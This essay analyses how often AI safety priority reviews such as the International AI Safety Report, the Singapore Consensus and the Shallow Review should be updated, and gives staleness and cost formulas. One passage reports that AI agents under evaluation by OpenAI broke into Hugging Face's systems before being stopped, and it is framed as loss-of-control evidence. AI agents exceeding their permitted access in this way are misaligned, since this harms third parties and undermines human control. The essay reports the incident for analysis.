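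Planning for the International AI Safety Report (2026) began in February 2025, the month after the first edition came out, and lasted until July. More than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and nearly 50 companies and civil society organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, about nine weeks after that cutoff. The gap for the IPCC's last physical science report was three times as long.

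The advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but they gave only technical feedback. According to the disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government can therefore welcome the report and later dispute its findings, which is harder after it has approved an IPCC summary sentence by sentence.

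The *International AI Safety Report*'s leaders thought one report a year was too slow, so they published two Key Updates in 2025. The first covered capabilities and their risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) and came out on 15 October (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management.

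Smaller teams produced the updates, with 18 writers for the first and 13 for the second. The updates also seem to have had less outside review. The full report's acknowledgements name about 70 individual reviewers, compared with five for the first update and three for the second. However, the advisory panel commented on all three documents, and a short text on a few topics needs fewer specialists.

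The main benefit of the updates was that readers didn't have to wait for the next edition to get newer evidence. On the day they came out, the updates were not necessarily much fresher than a full edition. Some benchmark results in the first update date from August, 6 to 11 weeks before publication. If every document had the same lag and people read them evenly through the year, the October update cut the average age of the latest evidence on capabilities by about two and a half months. The November update cut it by a little under two months for safeguards, because the full report replaced it ten weeks later. An update halfway between the editions would have cut it by three months.

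The leaders may have had reasons to publish the updates late in the year. In a press release from the International AI Safety Report, Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the edition planned for India's AI summit in February. Most of the writers were also preparing that edition, so the updates probably reused work they were already doing.

### A quiet year and a new UN panel

As of early December 2026, the team doesn't appear to have published another Key Update since the second edition in February. That ten-month gap is longer than the eight and a half months that the team's leaders found too long in 2025, and the second edition's newest evidence is now a year old.

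In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which they defined as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People stopped them, so the incident doesn't strictly contradict the February statement. But a policymaker who relied on the February edition would not know about some of the most important real-world evidence on loss of control.

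The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new United Nations body, assessed the incident about two months after it happened. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on 21 September. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It released the brief before final editing, as an "advance unedited version".

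The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one summary report a year from the UN's scientific panel on AI, plus thematic briefs whenever the panel considers them necessary. Its co-chairs may also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years, but the UN doesn't review or approve their findings.

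The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described a broad consensus in its first report and said it did not expect any member to endorse every point. One dissenting member can't hold up publication, whereas a single government can at the IPCC. However, readers can't tell which members disagree with which findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI times its reports to diplomatic meetings. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. That gave small ministries little time to read it. The panel published the summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French, so delegates who read neither language had only the summary. The next report is due for a second meeting in May 2027, which makes the first "yearly" interval about ten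 months.

The UN panel has also made the International AI Safety Report easier to keep up to date. The report's 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, partly to complement the panel's work, and focused on risks from the most advanced systems. Other groups could do the same, since a narrower document takes less time to revise.

### Singapore: wide agreement without a ranking

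Of the three yearly exercises, only the Singapore Consensus aims to set research priorities. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent priority lists. They sent the draft to the meeting's participants and a 14-member steering committee. The meeting was on 18 and 19 May, and they published the final version in July.

The International AI Safety Report included nothing published after November 2025, so anything the Singapore writers carried over unchanged was at least seven months old by July. They did add newer developments, including the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But groups that start from someone else's review still need a fresh search to find work published after that review's cutoff.

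Much of the document's authority comes from its participants, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. They spoke as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. Still, funders benefit from knowing that researchers at rival companies in the United States and China helped shape the same list.

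The writers set out to record points of broad consensus and don't rank them. A guide for policymakers at the front of the 2026 edition lists the directions that experts consider most urgent in seven areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety. By a simple count there are 35, plus another five that apply to every area, so the guide would be little help to a funder who can afford five projects.

Such a list grows easily because adding a topic harms nobody at the meeting, while ranking a colleague's topic 30th starts an argument. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting scores privately, but the top area in their survey had only three ratings. The Singapore organisers have over 100 experts in one place for two days. They could ask each expert to score the topics privately, then publish the results next to the agreed text. This would give funders a ranking without the group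 having to negotiate one.

Spending more time probably wouldn't be enough to produce a sharper list. Astro2020 took astronomers about three years, but it produced a ranking because a committee of 20 was assigned to write one after hundreds of others had given their views. The Singapore process gathers views but doesn't have a committee turn them into a ranking.

### The Shallow Review: quick work and late corrections

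A small team at Arb Research makes the Shallow Review, with funding from Coefficient Giving. In 2025, the editors spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 entries, or 140 hours in total. The finished review has about 800 links, so they averaged around ten minutes per link, not counting time spent collecting and sorting the links. They stopped taking in new work on 30 November and published the review online by the end of December.

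The editors asked ten friends and 50 researchers to check the 80-page draft, but these outside checks did not catch the invented paper titles in the AE Studio entry. The web address of a critique in the same entry contained "example-critique", which suggests that a language model had filled in a placeholder. The reader who reported the errors could not say how many other entries had the same problem.

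The editors replied that people had written the whole review. But according to *Methodology*, they used language models to extract details from web pages and to help with the final formatting, so one of those steps may have introduced the false titles. A busy expert will probably notice a missing important agenda more easily than a plausible but wrong title. Software could do much of the work of opening every link and comparing titles.

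The weak coverage of critiques may do more harm to a funder. The editors looked for objections by checking which posts and papers cited each piece of work, but they describe their coverage as probably "severely lacking". The review also mostly covers work that researchers can already write up as a paper. A funder who relied on it might overrate established agendas, because the entries list many outputs but few objections or early-stage alternatives.

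One editor told a reader that the team was thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". A live version could add new work and corrections within days. But the editors would no longer have one finished draft each year to send to 50 people, so they would need to find checkers for each change. Unless they kept dated copies, nobody could compare one year with the next.

### Little time left to save

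The table gives each document's lag, or the longest possible lag where the exact date of its newest evidence is unclear.

| Document | Newest evidence | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | August 2025 or later | 15 October 2025 | At most 11 weeks |
| Second Key Update | Mid-October 2025 or later | 25 November 2025 | At most 6 weeks |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About 9 weeks |
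| Singapore Consensus, second edition | 19 May 2026 or later | July 2026 | At most 10 weeks |
| Shallow Review, third edition | 30 November 2025 | By 31 December 2025 | At most 4½ weeks |

These lags are far shorter than the median of eight months for medical reviews. A yearly document with a two-month lag is eight months out of date on average. Removing the lag would reduce this to six months, while publishing every six months with the same lag would reduce it to five. The teams behind these three exercises have already cut most of the lag they can.

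Publishing more often would add work for people who are already busy. If all 100 participants attended both days, the Singapore meeting alone took 200 working days, not counting travel and reading drafts. Writing the Shallow Review's entries took about 18 working days.

These documents also share many contributors. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee with three of the report's senior advisers. Two of the 2026 Singapore edition's three lead writers had also worked on the report. The first Key Update had 18 writers, all of whom are credited in the full edition that followed four months later, 16 as writers and two as advisers.

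This overlap saves time, because people who have just reviewed the evidence for one document can reuse it in another. But the documents also confirm each other's conclusions less than they would if separate people had written them. If the same few writers overlook a problem, it may be missing from all the documents. A group that wants to publish twice a year might do better to recruit a second team than to ask the first one to work faster.

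### Who acts on these reviews?

There is little public evidence that any of these reviews has changed a decision by a funder or government. Bengio and colleagues write that they hope the Singapore list can inform research funding, and the team behind the International AI Safety Report said its findings would inform discussions at the summit in India, but both were describing what they wanted to happen.

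The Australian government has at least told people about the reports. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) page summarises that update and names the Australian expert on the advisory panel. On its page about the first update, the department concluded that AI's rapid progress pointed to the need for more work on governing it. Officials evidently read the updates, but neither page mentions a new rule or a change in spending.

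Coefficient Giving's support for the Shallow Review is a slightly stronger sign, because a funder that pays for a map of the field may well intend to use it, but this doesn't show that the map changed any grant. Ideas can also pass from funders to reviews. The Shallow Review lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals among other attempts to map the field, alongside the Singapore Consensus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

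Some of the influence reviews have on funding would not show up in public documents. The UK AI Security Institute provides staff for the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, sent someone to the Singapore meeting and funds alignment research. Its staff could easily use what they learn from the report and the meeting when they write a call for proposals, without citing either. Funders could make this influence visible by naming, in each new call, the reviews they consulted and anything they changed as a result. Until they do, nobody can show that a more recent edition would influence more funding, so the case for publishing more often has to rest on how quickly the contents go out of date.

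### Can AI shorten a review?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI-assisted screening of the literature may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. The time to publication would usually fall by a smaller percentage. If screening takes one month of a six-month review, cutting that month by 60% saves about 18 days, and the experts still need just as long to read the draft and argue about it.

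The Shallow Review has few formal steps, so its editors had more to gain from automation. They collected about 300 links by hand, then built software to gather more from the web. They used a language model to discard irrelevant links and assign the rest to agendas. According to *Methodology*, they gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. It still systematically missed relevant work, and the editors ended up reviewing and reclassifying the filtered links by hand.

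The editors had even less success when they asked AI to revise their categories to fit the new papers. They also tried automatic clustering, which groups papers by similarity, but the results weren't very good. Newer models might do better than the ones they used in 2025. But the categories depend partly on which people work together and what they hope to achieve, and papers often leave this out.

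Choosing between research ideas is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses only the judgements they were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

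The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would get 46 on average. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would match the preferred answers 77% of the time.

Even on pairs where the judges felt sure, another expert would probably disagree with them almost a quarter of the time. So if two panels rank the same list a few months apart, some items will change places only because the panels have different members.

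The test may underrate both the researchers and Fable 5. In the discussion under *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and apparently could not search the web. A model with more time and access to earlier work might agree with experts more often, though the experts might also change their minds with more time.

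*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger experiment, gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what people in each area published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind comparisons with real papers, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest behind on likelihood of success.

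This is fairly encouraging for groups that write lists of broad topics. A model could suggest what is missing from an old list, and experts could reject the bad suggestions in an afternoon. It is less encouraging for funders, who choose between specific projects.

Both studies mainly measure whether models agree with people, and the people may be wrong. A model that spotted a good idea the experts had undervalued would lose points in TASTE. The *IdeaTaste* reviewers gave the lowest marks to proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that the models found few good ideas that people had missed, but those marks also came from experts and could be wrong too. A fairer test would record which proposals the models and the experts preferred, fund some of each, and compare the results when the grants end.

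## Calculating a cycle length from rates and costs

A group can calculate a cycle length for its own list instead of copying astronomers or the IPCC. It needs to estimate how fast its priorities lapse (how soon an informed panel would stop endorsing them), how long an exercise takes, what it costs and how much depends on the result. Most of these figures are guesses, and every number below is an assumption unless the text names a source.

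### The average share of outdated priorities

This calculation assumes that priorities lapse at a constant rate of *r* a year, equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. The examples use a half-life of two years, the short end of the range that the two Singapore editions suggest, so *r* is about 0.35. The production lag *L* and cycle length *T* are in years.

The chance that a priority still holds when its evidence is *a* years old is e^(−*ra*). While an edition is in use, its evidence ages from *L* to *L* + *T* years. Averaging the chance over that period and subtracting the result from one gives the average staleness:

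average outdated share = 1 − e^(−*rL*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*)

| Cycle | Lag | Outdated at publication | Average | Outdated at replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 years | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| 6 years | 1 year | 29% | 70% | 91% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 8% | 16% | 23% |

Shortening the cycle from ten years to one makes a large difference, but further cuts soon achieve little. With a three-month lag, halving the cycle from a year to six months lowers the average share of priorities that have lapsed from 23% to 16%. Two more halvings lower it to 12% and then 10%. The average can't fall below 8% however often the group publishes, because 8% of the priorities lapse during the lag.

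Once the cycle is short, the group should therefore work on the lag. On a six-month cycle, cutting the lag from three months to one brings the average down to 11%, which is better than doubling the number of editions. A lag this short is possible for small changes. McFarlane and colleagues report that NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update to its COVID-19 advice after deciding to make one, helped by a standing panel of experts and data from other organisations.

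Search engines face a similar problem, because their stored copies of web pages go out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the same formula, without the lag, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*. They also found that evenly spaced visits keep copies current more of the time than irregular ones. If a page changes once a day on average and the search engine visits it once a day, its copy is current 63% of the time with evenly spaced visits and 50% with visits at random times.

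The same holds for the age of evidence. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how engineers keep data fresh, gives a formula for average age that also covers uneven intervals. With equal intervals and a constant lag, the average age is the lag plus half the cycle. If a group alternates gaps of 6 and 18 months, the average age is the lag plus 7.5 months, compared with the lag plus 6 months for a yearly list.

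Yates and colleagues also warn that sending updates as fast as possible can leave the recipient with older information, because the updates queue up. The same could happen to a panel that relies on a few busy reviewers. If moving from yearly to half-yearly editions stretched the lag from three months to six, the group would do twice the work and the average outdated share would still be 23%.

### Adding the cost of an exercise

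Let *K* be the cost of one prioritization exercise, including participants' time, and let *V* be the yearly value at stake, meaning how much more a year of funding achieves under a fully current list than under a fully outdated one. For example, a funder that spends $40 million a year and thinks grants for outdated priorities achieve 20% less has a *V* of $8 million. The yearly cost to minimise is then

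*K* ÷ *T* + *V* × average outdated share

While the cycle is short compared with the half-life, the outdated share is close to *rL* + *rT*/2. Only two parts of the total then depend on the cycle, *K*/*T* and *VrT*/2, and their sum is smallest when

*T* = √(2*K* ÷ (*rV*))

With *V* at $8 million, a $1 million exercise should happen every 0.85 years and a $5 million one every 1.9 years.

Computer engineers use the same square-root rule to decide how often a large machine should save its work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives the interval as √(2 × average time between failures × time needed to save). For a priority list, the average life of a priority (1/*r*, or 2.9 years) replaces the time between failures, and the exercise's cost as a fraction of a year's value (*K*/*V*, or an eighth of a year) replaces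 the saving time.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the best interval is where the two kinds of waste are about equal. In the $1 million example, the group spends about $1.2 million a year on reviews and loses about the same amount to priorities that go out of date between them. A group that thinks it loses far more from outdated priorities than it spends on reviews should probably review them more often, unless the lag causes most of the loss.

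The exact optimum satisfies

1 − (1 + *rT*)e^(−*rT*) = *rK*e^(*rL*) ÷ *V*

*Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on how often to check equipment such as standby generators, has an equation of the same form. With a three-month lag, the exact formula gives about 1.0 years for the $1 million exercise and 2.7 years for the $5 million one. Both are longer than the rough rule's results.

Most of the gap arises because a priority can lapse only once. Under the rough rule, the outdated share rises in a straight line and reaches 69% when the evidence is two years old. The true figure is 50%, because fewer sound priorities remain to lapse as time passes. Waiting therefore costs less than the rough rule implies, and the error grows as the cycle lengthens. The rest of the gap comes from the lag. Because 8% of a new edition is already outdated, the money spent on it buys a little less. With no lag,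 the exact answers would be 0.95 and 2.5 years.

### When faster change favours fewer reviews

A new edition starts out worth *V*e^(−*rL*) a year, and its value then fades at rate *r*. Even if nobody ever replaced it, it would return only *V*e^(−*rL*)/*r* over its whole life, or about $21 million here. An exercise that costs more than this is never worth repeating, at any interval. (Unless the first edition has some extra value, it isn't worth doing once.)

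Faster change lowers this ceiling. With a half-life of six months, an edition returns about $4.1 million over its life, so a $5 million exercise loses money at any cycle length. The table gives the best cycle for other half-lives, with the same *V* and lag.

| Half-life | Best cycle, $1 million exercise | Best cycle, $5 million exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 4 years | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
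| 2 years | 1.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 0.7 years | Never worth repeating |

As priorities lapse faster, the best cycle for the $5 million exercise first shortens, then lengthens again, reaching about three years at a half-life of 0.7 years. If the half-life is below about seven months, the exercise is not worth doing. When the field moves faster, reviewing more often therefore makes sense only if the exercise is cheap compared with what it protects. A group with an expensive process and very short-lived priorities would do better to run a cheaper process, or to list broader problems that last longer.

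Companies that run machine learning models face a similar choice about when to retrain them, because a model gets worse as the world changes from what its training data described. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over a given period. The limit falls as the cost of retraining rises relative to the largest improvement one more round of data can bring. If the limit is below one, the company should keep the old model.

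Cho and Garcia-Molina found the same pattern within a single collection. In one example, five pages change 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day in total. It keeps the most copies current by visiting each of the first four pages between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never visiting the fifth. According to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020), the best policy may often ignore pages that change too fast.

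For a priority list, this suggests leaving out specific techniques that will probably lapse before the next edition. But the advice depends on counting each item as either current or outdated, however long it has been outdated. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised how long copies had been out of date, the best policy visited all five pages about equally often, with slightly more visits to the fastest-changing page. Importance also matters. A page that many people request should be visited more often, and a funder that puts a third of its money into one fast-moving technique can't leave it off the list.

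### How long to deliberate

The calculation has so far counted only the harm from the lag, but part of the lag is deliberation, which builds authority. Suppose authority rises as 1 − e^(−*L*/*s*), where *s* is the number of years authority takes to reach 63% of its maximum. Authority keeps rising with more deliberation, but each extra month adds less.

An edition's value on publication is then proportional to authority times the share of priorities that still hold, or (1 − e^(−*L*/*s*)) × e^(−*rL*). This is highest when the next week of deliberation would add as much through authority as it loses through lapsed priorities, which happens at

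*L* = *s* × ln(1 + 1 ÷ (*rs*))

The cycle length doesn't appear in this formula, because shortening the cycle raises the value of a hasty list and a careful one by the same percentage. The group can therefore choose the lag first and then work out the cycle. With *s* at six months, the results are:

| Half-life | Best lag | Authority reached | Still current at publication | Best cycle, $1 million exercise |
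|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7 years | 97% | 89% | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.96 years | 85% | 72% | 1.25 years |
| 6 months | 0.45 years | 59% | 54% | 1.3 years |

In the last two rows, priorities lapse four times faster, yet the best cycle length hardly changes, while the best lag falls by more than half. When a field speeds up, a group may therefore need to finish each review sooner without holding reviews more often.

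These lags are much longer than the three months in the earlier examples, but the two results concern different kinds of delay. The weeks a finished draft spends waiting for a designer or a launch event add no authority, so nothing is lost by cutting them. Cutting the time that experts spend reading and arguing may reduce the list's authority. The value also changes fairly slowly near the best lag. With a two-year half-life, six months of deliberation achieves 53% of the value of a fully current and fully trusted list, compared with 61% at the best lag. Three months achieves only 36%.

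The formula is most useful for comparing groups. For a funder writing a list for its own grants, *s* might be five weeks (0.1 years), and the best lag is about four months. For a group that needs rival companies and governments to accept the result, *s* might be a year, and the best lag is 16 months. These values of *s* are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured it for any such document.

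Authority may also work more like a threshold. *Age of Information for Updates with Distortion* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2019) studies a system in which longer processing improves an update while its information ages. When every update must meet a minimum standard, the best processing time is always the shortest one that meets it. If a group's sponsors will act on anything with at least 80% authority, and *s* is six months, the group should stop after about ten months and publish. A group that needs a government's signature is probably closer to this case, since a nearly signed document may be worth very little.

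### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the earlier example (a $1 million exercise, $8 million at stake, a two-year half-life and a three-month lag) and changes one input at a time. It leaves out authority.

| Input | Best cycle if five times smaller | Starting point | Best cycle if five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the exercise | 0.4 years | 1.0 years | 2.7 years |
| Value at stake | 2.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |
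| Half-life | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Lag | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |

The best cycle length depends mostly on the ratio of cost to value. The half-life matters less because its two effects partly cancel out. A shorter half-life makes the current list worse, but it also makes the next list less worth buying. Clinical guidelines, for example, change much more slowly. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that 25 of 113 recommendations in four Spanish guidelines might have needed an update after about four to five years. At a constant rate, that is a half-life of roughly 13 years, more than six times the one assumed here, yet the best cycle for a $1 million exercise would only rise from 1.0 to 2.3 years.

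The value at stake is the hardest input to estimate, because someone has to judge how much less a grant achieves when its priority is outdated. If the loss is 5% instead of 20%, *V* falls to $2 million and the best cycle lengthens to 2.3 years. The cost of a review is easier to estimate. If each of the Singapore meeting's roughly 200 working days cost $1,000, and travel, reading and drafting doubled the total, a similar exercise would cost $400,000 and the best cycle would be about seven months.

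However, choosing a slightly wrong cycle length adds little to the total cost. Holding that $400,000 exercise yearly would raise the total yearly cost by only about 8%. In the $1 million example, the total is $2.8 million a year with yearly reviews, $3.3 million with reviews every six months and $3.2 million with reviews every two years. It reaches $5 million only with reviews every three months.

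Businesses use the same square-root rule to decide how much stock to order at a time. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* shows that errors in the inputs affect costs only weakly, with sensitivity growing as the fourth root of the uncertainty. If a group knows *K*/(*rV*) only to within a 16-fold range and uses the geometric middle of that range, its cycle will be between half and twice the ideal length. The part of the cost that depends on cycle length will then be at most 25% too high, as long as the rough rule applies.

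More elaborate methods may gain very little. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in a paper also called *Inspection policies*, compared the best possible schedule for inspecting a machine with three simpler approximations. The approximations put the first inspection at between 114 and 131 time units, compared with 123 in the best schedule, but their total cost was never more than 0.5% above the minimum. A group that has narrowed its cycle length to between nine and fifteen months can reasonably pick whatever length fits the date of the next funding call.

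### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that priorities lapse at a steady rate. Web pages fit this assumption well. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked about 720,000 pages every day for four months in 1999, and for pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted curve. The COVID-19 advice that McFarlane and colleagues followed fits less well. A quarter of the recommendations had changed or gone after 332 days and half after 739, which is close to a steady rate. But three quarters had lapsed after 781 days, just six weeks later, when at a steady rate that would have taken about 1,480 days.

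Priorities in alignment could also lapse together, for example when one new model makes several lines of work pointless. This doesn't change the average outdated share, but it changes what a typical review finds. With 20 independent priorities and a two-year half-life, the chance that none lapses in a given year is about one in 1,000. If all 20 could only lapse together, none would lapse in 71% of years and all would lapse in the rest. Most yearly reviews would then be wasted, and the others would come an average of six months after the priorities lapsed.

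Priorities might also become more likely to lapse as they age. *Inspection Policies* works through the case of a machine whose failure rate rises steadily. The first check comes after about 206 time units, the second 102 later, and the gaps keep shrinking. The effect would be weaker for a revised list, which mixes old and new priorities, but a group that has just rewritten its list from scratch could probably wait a little longer than usual before the first review.

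Staleness also doesn't count missing topics, such as the eight that the second Singapore edition added. Those eight correspond to a rate of roughly 0.19 a year. If a missing topic does as much harm as an outdated one, adding this rate to *r* shortens the best cycle for a $1 million exercise from 12 months to about 10.

The harm also may not rise in proportion to the outdated share. Yates and colleagues allow for penalties that jump at a certain age. Suppose funders stop consulting a list once a third of it is outdated. With a two-year half-life, this happens when the evidence is 14 months old. A group with a three-month lag would need a new edition within about 11 months, even if the cost formula gave a longer cycle.

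In the deliberation formula, every edition starts with no authority. In practice, readers who trusted the last edition will probably give the next one some credit. If an edition starts with half of the maximum authority, the best lag in the two-year example falls from 0.96 years to 0.61. New groups should therefore take longer over their first edition than over later ones. But readers might also lose trust if the list changes too often, as astronomers would fear for a telescope that needs Congress's support for decades. The model has no term for this, so the cycles it produces are probably too short for documents that protect long projects.

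The calculation also ignores the harm of switching. When a priority has lapsed, researchers have to change direction once, whether they learn of it early or late, so this has little effect on the best cycle length. Mistaken changes do affect it, because each new edition is another chance to drop a sound priority. If such mistakes cost $500,000 per edition, the $1 million exercise effectively costs $1.5 million, and its best cycle lengthens from 1.0 to 1.25 years. In one example from Kaio and Osaki's model of machine inspections, raising the chance of a false alarm from zero to 20% delayed the best first inspection from 15 to 25 time units, though later inspections then came closer together.

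These formulas all fix the interval in advance, so they don't account for what people learn between reviews. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) notes that when a search engine receives signals that particular pages have changed, visiting them at fixed rates is no longer the best policy. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders were a signal of this kind, and a group that reviewed its priorities only once a year could have taken a year to respond.

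## Combining several cycles and setting rules for early review

A group can respond to news faster, without redoing its whole document, if it gives each part its own review cycle. No single interval suits every part, because most priority lists mix problems that will stay open for years, agendas that may last two to four years, and techniques that may last less than a year.

In a layered document, the layer revised least often describes the problems, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. The middle layer ranks the agendas that might solve them. The most frequent layer consists of short interim updates that cover only what has changed since the last ranking.

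### A calendar for three years

Suppose several funders agree to share a list starting in January 2027, and the largest opens a call for proposals every September. The numbers of working days below are assumptions.

| Layer | How often | Working days each time | Who has to agree | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Every three years | 350 | The sponsors, after a meeting of about 100 experts | Anything |
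| Ranking of agendas | Every year | 120 | Most of a 20-member panel | Which agendas are listed, and their order |
| Interim update | Every three months | 20 | Two editors, after outside experts check the draft | Can add provisional topics and mark priorities as "in doubt" |

Of the 350 days, 200 are for a two-day meeting as large as Singapore's, 50 for reading the draft, and 100 for writing and organising. For the ranking, each panel member works four days and staff work 40. An interim update takes the editors 16 days and eight outside experts half a day each. That is generous for three months of news, since the Shallow Review took its editors about 18 days and covered a whole year.

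| Date | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | Update, used as evidence for the problem statement | Update | Update |
| End of April | Problem statement | – | – |
| End of May | Update; panel stops taking evidence | Update; panel stops taking evidence | Update; panel stops taking evidence |
| End of August | Ranking and update | Ranking and update | Ranking and update |
| 1 September | Call opens | Call opens | Call opens |
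| End of November | Update | Update | Update; planning starts for the 2030 statement |

The August update covers evidence that arrived too late for the panel, so applicants can see it without the panel having to reopen a ranking it has just agreed on.

The calendar takes 950 working days, 550 in 2027 and 200 in each of the next two years. The group would therefore do better to borrow staff for the first year than to hire a permanent team large enough for that year's work.

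Each layer of review needs only enough authority to justify the changes it can make. Two editors are enough to mark a priority as in doubt because the priority keeps its rank until the panel next meets, though a funder may hold back a grant in the meantime. If the editors could delete priorities, any researcher who lost one would have good reason to demand a larger and slower process.

The previous section's square-root rule would favour more frequent rankings. At $1,000 a working day, each ranking costs $120,000. With $8 million a year at stake and a half-life of two years, the rule suggests a new ranking every three and a half months. But a ranking published in December would not affect any of the largest funder's money until the following September. If most of the money went out in quarterly batches, as in ARIA's current call, the group should probably rank agendas at least twice a year.

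### Comparison with simpler schedules

A single yearly edition could repeat the whole process, including the large meeting. Merging the problem statement and the ranking would save some drafting, so suppose this edition takes 450 days of work a year. A smaller edition could leave everything to the 20-member panel and take 160 days, including the search for evidence.

A continuously edited document would need about 390 days of work a year: 220 from two half-time editors, 120 from a panel that meets for half a day each month, and 50 from outside experts. The table compares all four, again assuming that agendas have a half-life of two years.

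| Schedule | Working days over three years | Average share of agendas outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Layered calendar | 950 | 7% to 23% |
| Yearly edition with a large meeting | 1,350 | 23% |
| Yearly edition by a small panel | 480 | 23% |
| Continuously edited document | 1,170 | 4% |

The layered calendar reaches 7% only if the interim updates catch every lapsed agenda within a month and readers act on the marks. If the updates catch half of the lapsed agendas, the figure is about 15%. If nobody reads the updates, the group has spent 240 days on them and its readers are no better informed than readers of a yearly edition.

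A funder that writes a list only for its own September call should choose the small panel. About 8% of the panel's list would be outdated when the call opens, the same as with the layered ranking, and the panel takes half the work. Layers are worthwhile when several funders use the list at different times of year, or when outsiders have to endorse the problem statement but can't meet every year.

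If problems last, rewriting the problem statement less often makes it only slightly more outdated. With a half-life of ten years, a statement rewritten every three years would be 11% outdated on average, compared with 5% for one rewritten yearly. The two extra statements that yearly rewriting requires every three years would take 700 working days. The ten-year half-life is a guess, though nearly all of davidad's problems still had agendas after two years.

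Continuous editing keeps the list most current, but applicants would find it harder to use. Someone who started a proposal in October might learn in November that the topic had dropped ten places. A government also can't endorse a text that may change the next day. The editors could solve both problems by publishing a dated copy every three months, but these copies would closely resemble the layered calendar's updates.

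People revise the layers at different times, so the layers can stop matching. A layered document should give each problem a permanent number and show the current version of all three layers on one page.

### Which topics need continuous updating

Medical researchers have faced this choice with living systematic reviews, which they revise as new studies appear, often searching for them every month. Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, considers this method suitable when the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the answer. When a question no longer meets these conditions, reviewers can return to ordinary updates.

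An alignment group can apply the same test to each topic separately. The question of whether interpretability tools beat simpler methods would have passed in 2025, because funders were choosing between them and results were arriving quickly. The claim that values are fragile and hard to specify would fail, because hardly any single result could change its place on a list of priorities.

The COVID-19 guidelines studied by McFarlane and colleagues give some idea of the workload. NICE staff made 791 updates and withdrawals across 1,182 recommendations, not counting minor edits. Drug advice changed fastest, so a team that checked everything equally often would have spent much of its time on advice that had not changed.

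In alignment, finding people to check the changes may be harder than writing them up. Writing the Shallow Review's 2025 entries would take less than 12 hours a month if spread over a year. But asking all 50 of its outside researchers to check the changes every month would require 600 requests a year, compared with 32 for asking eight people before each quarterly update.

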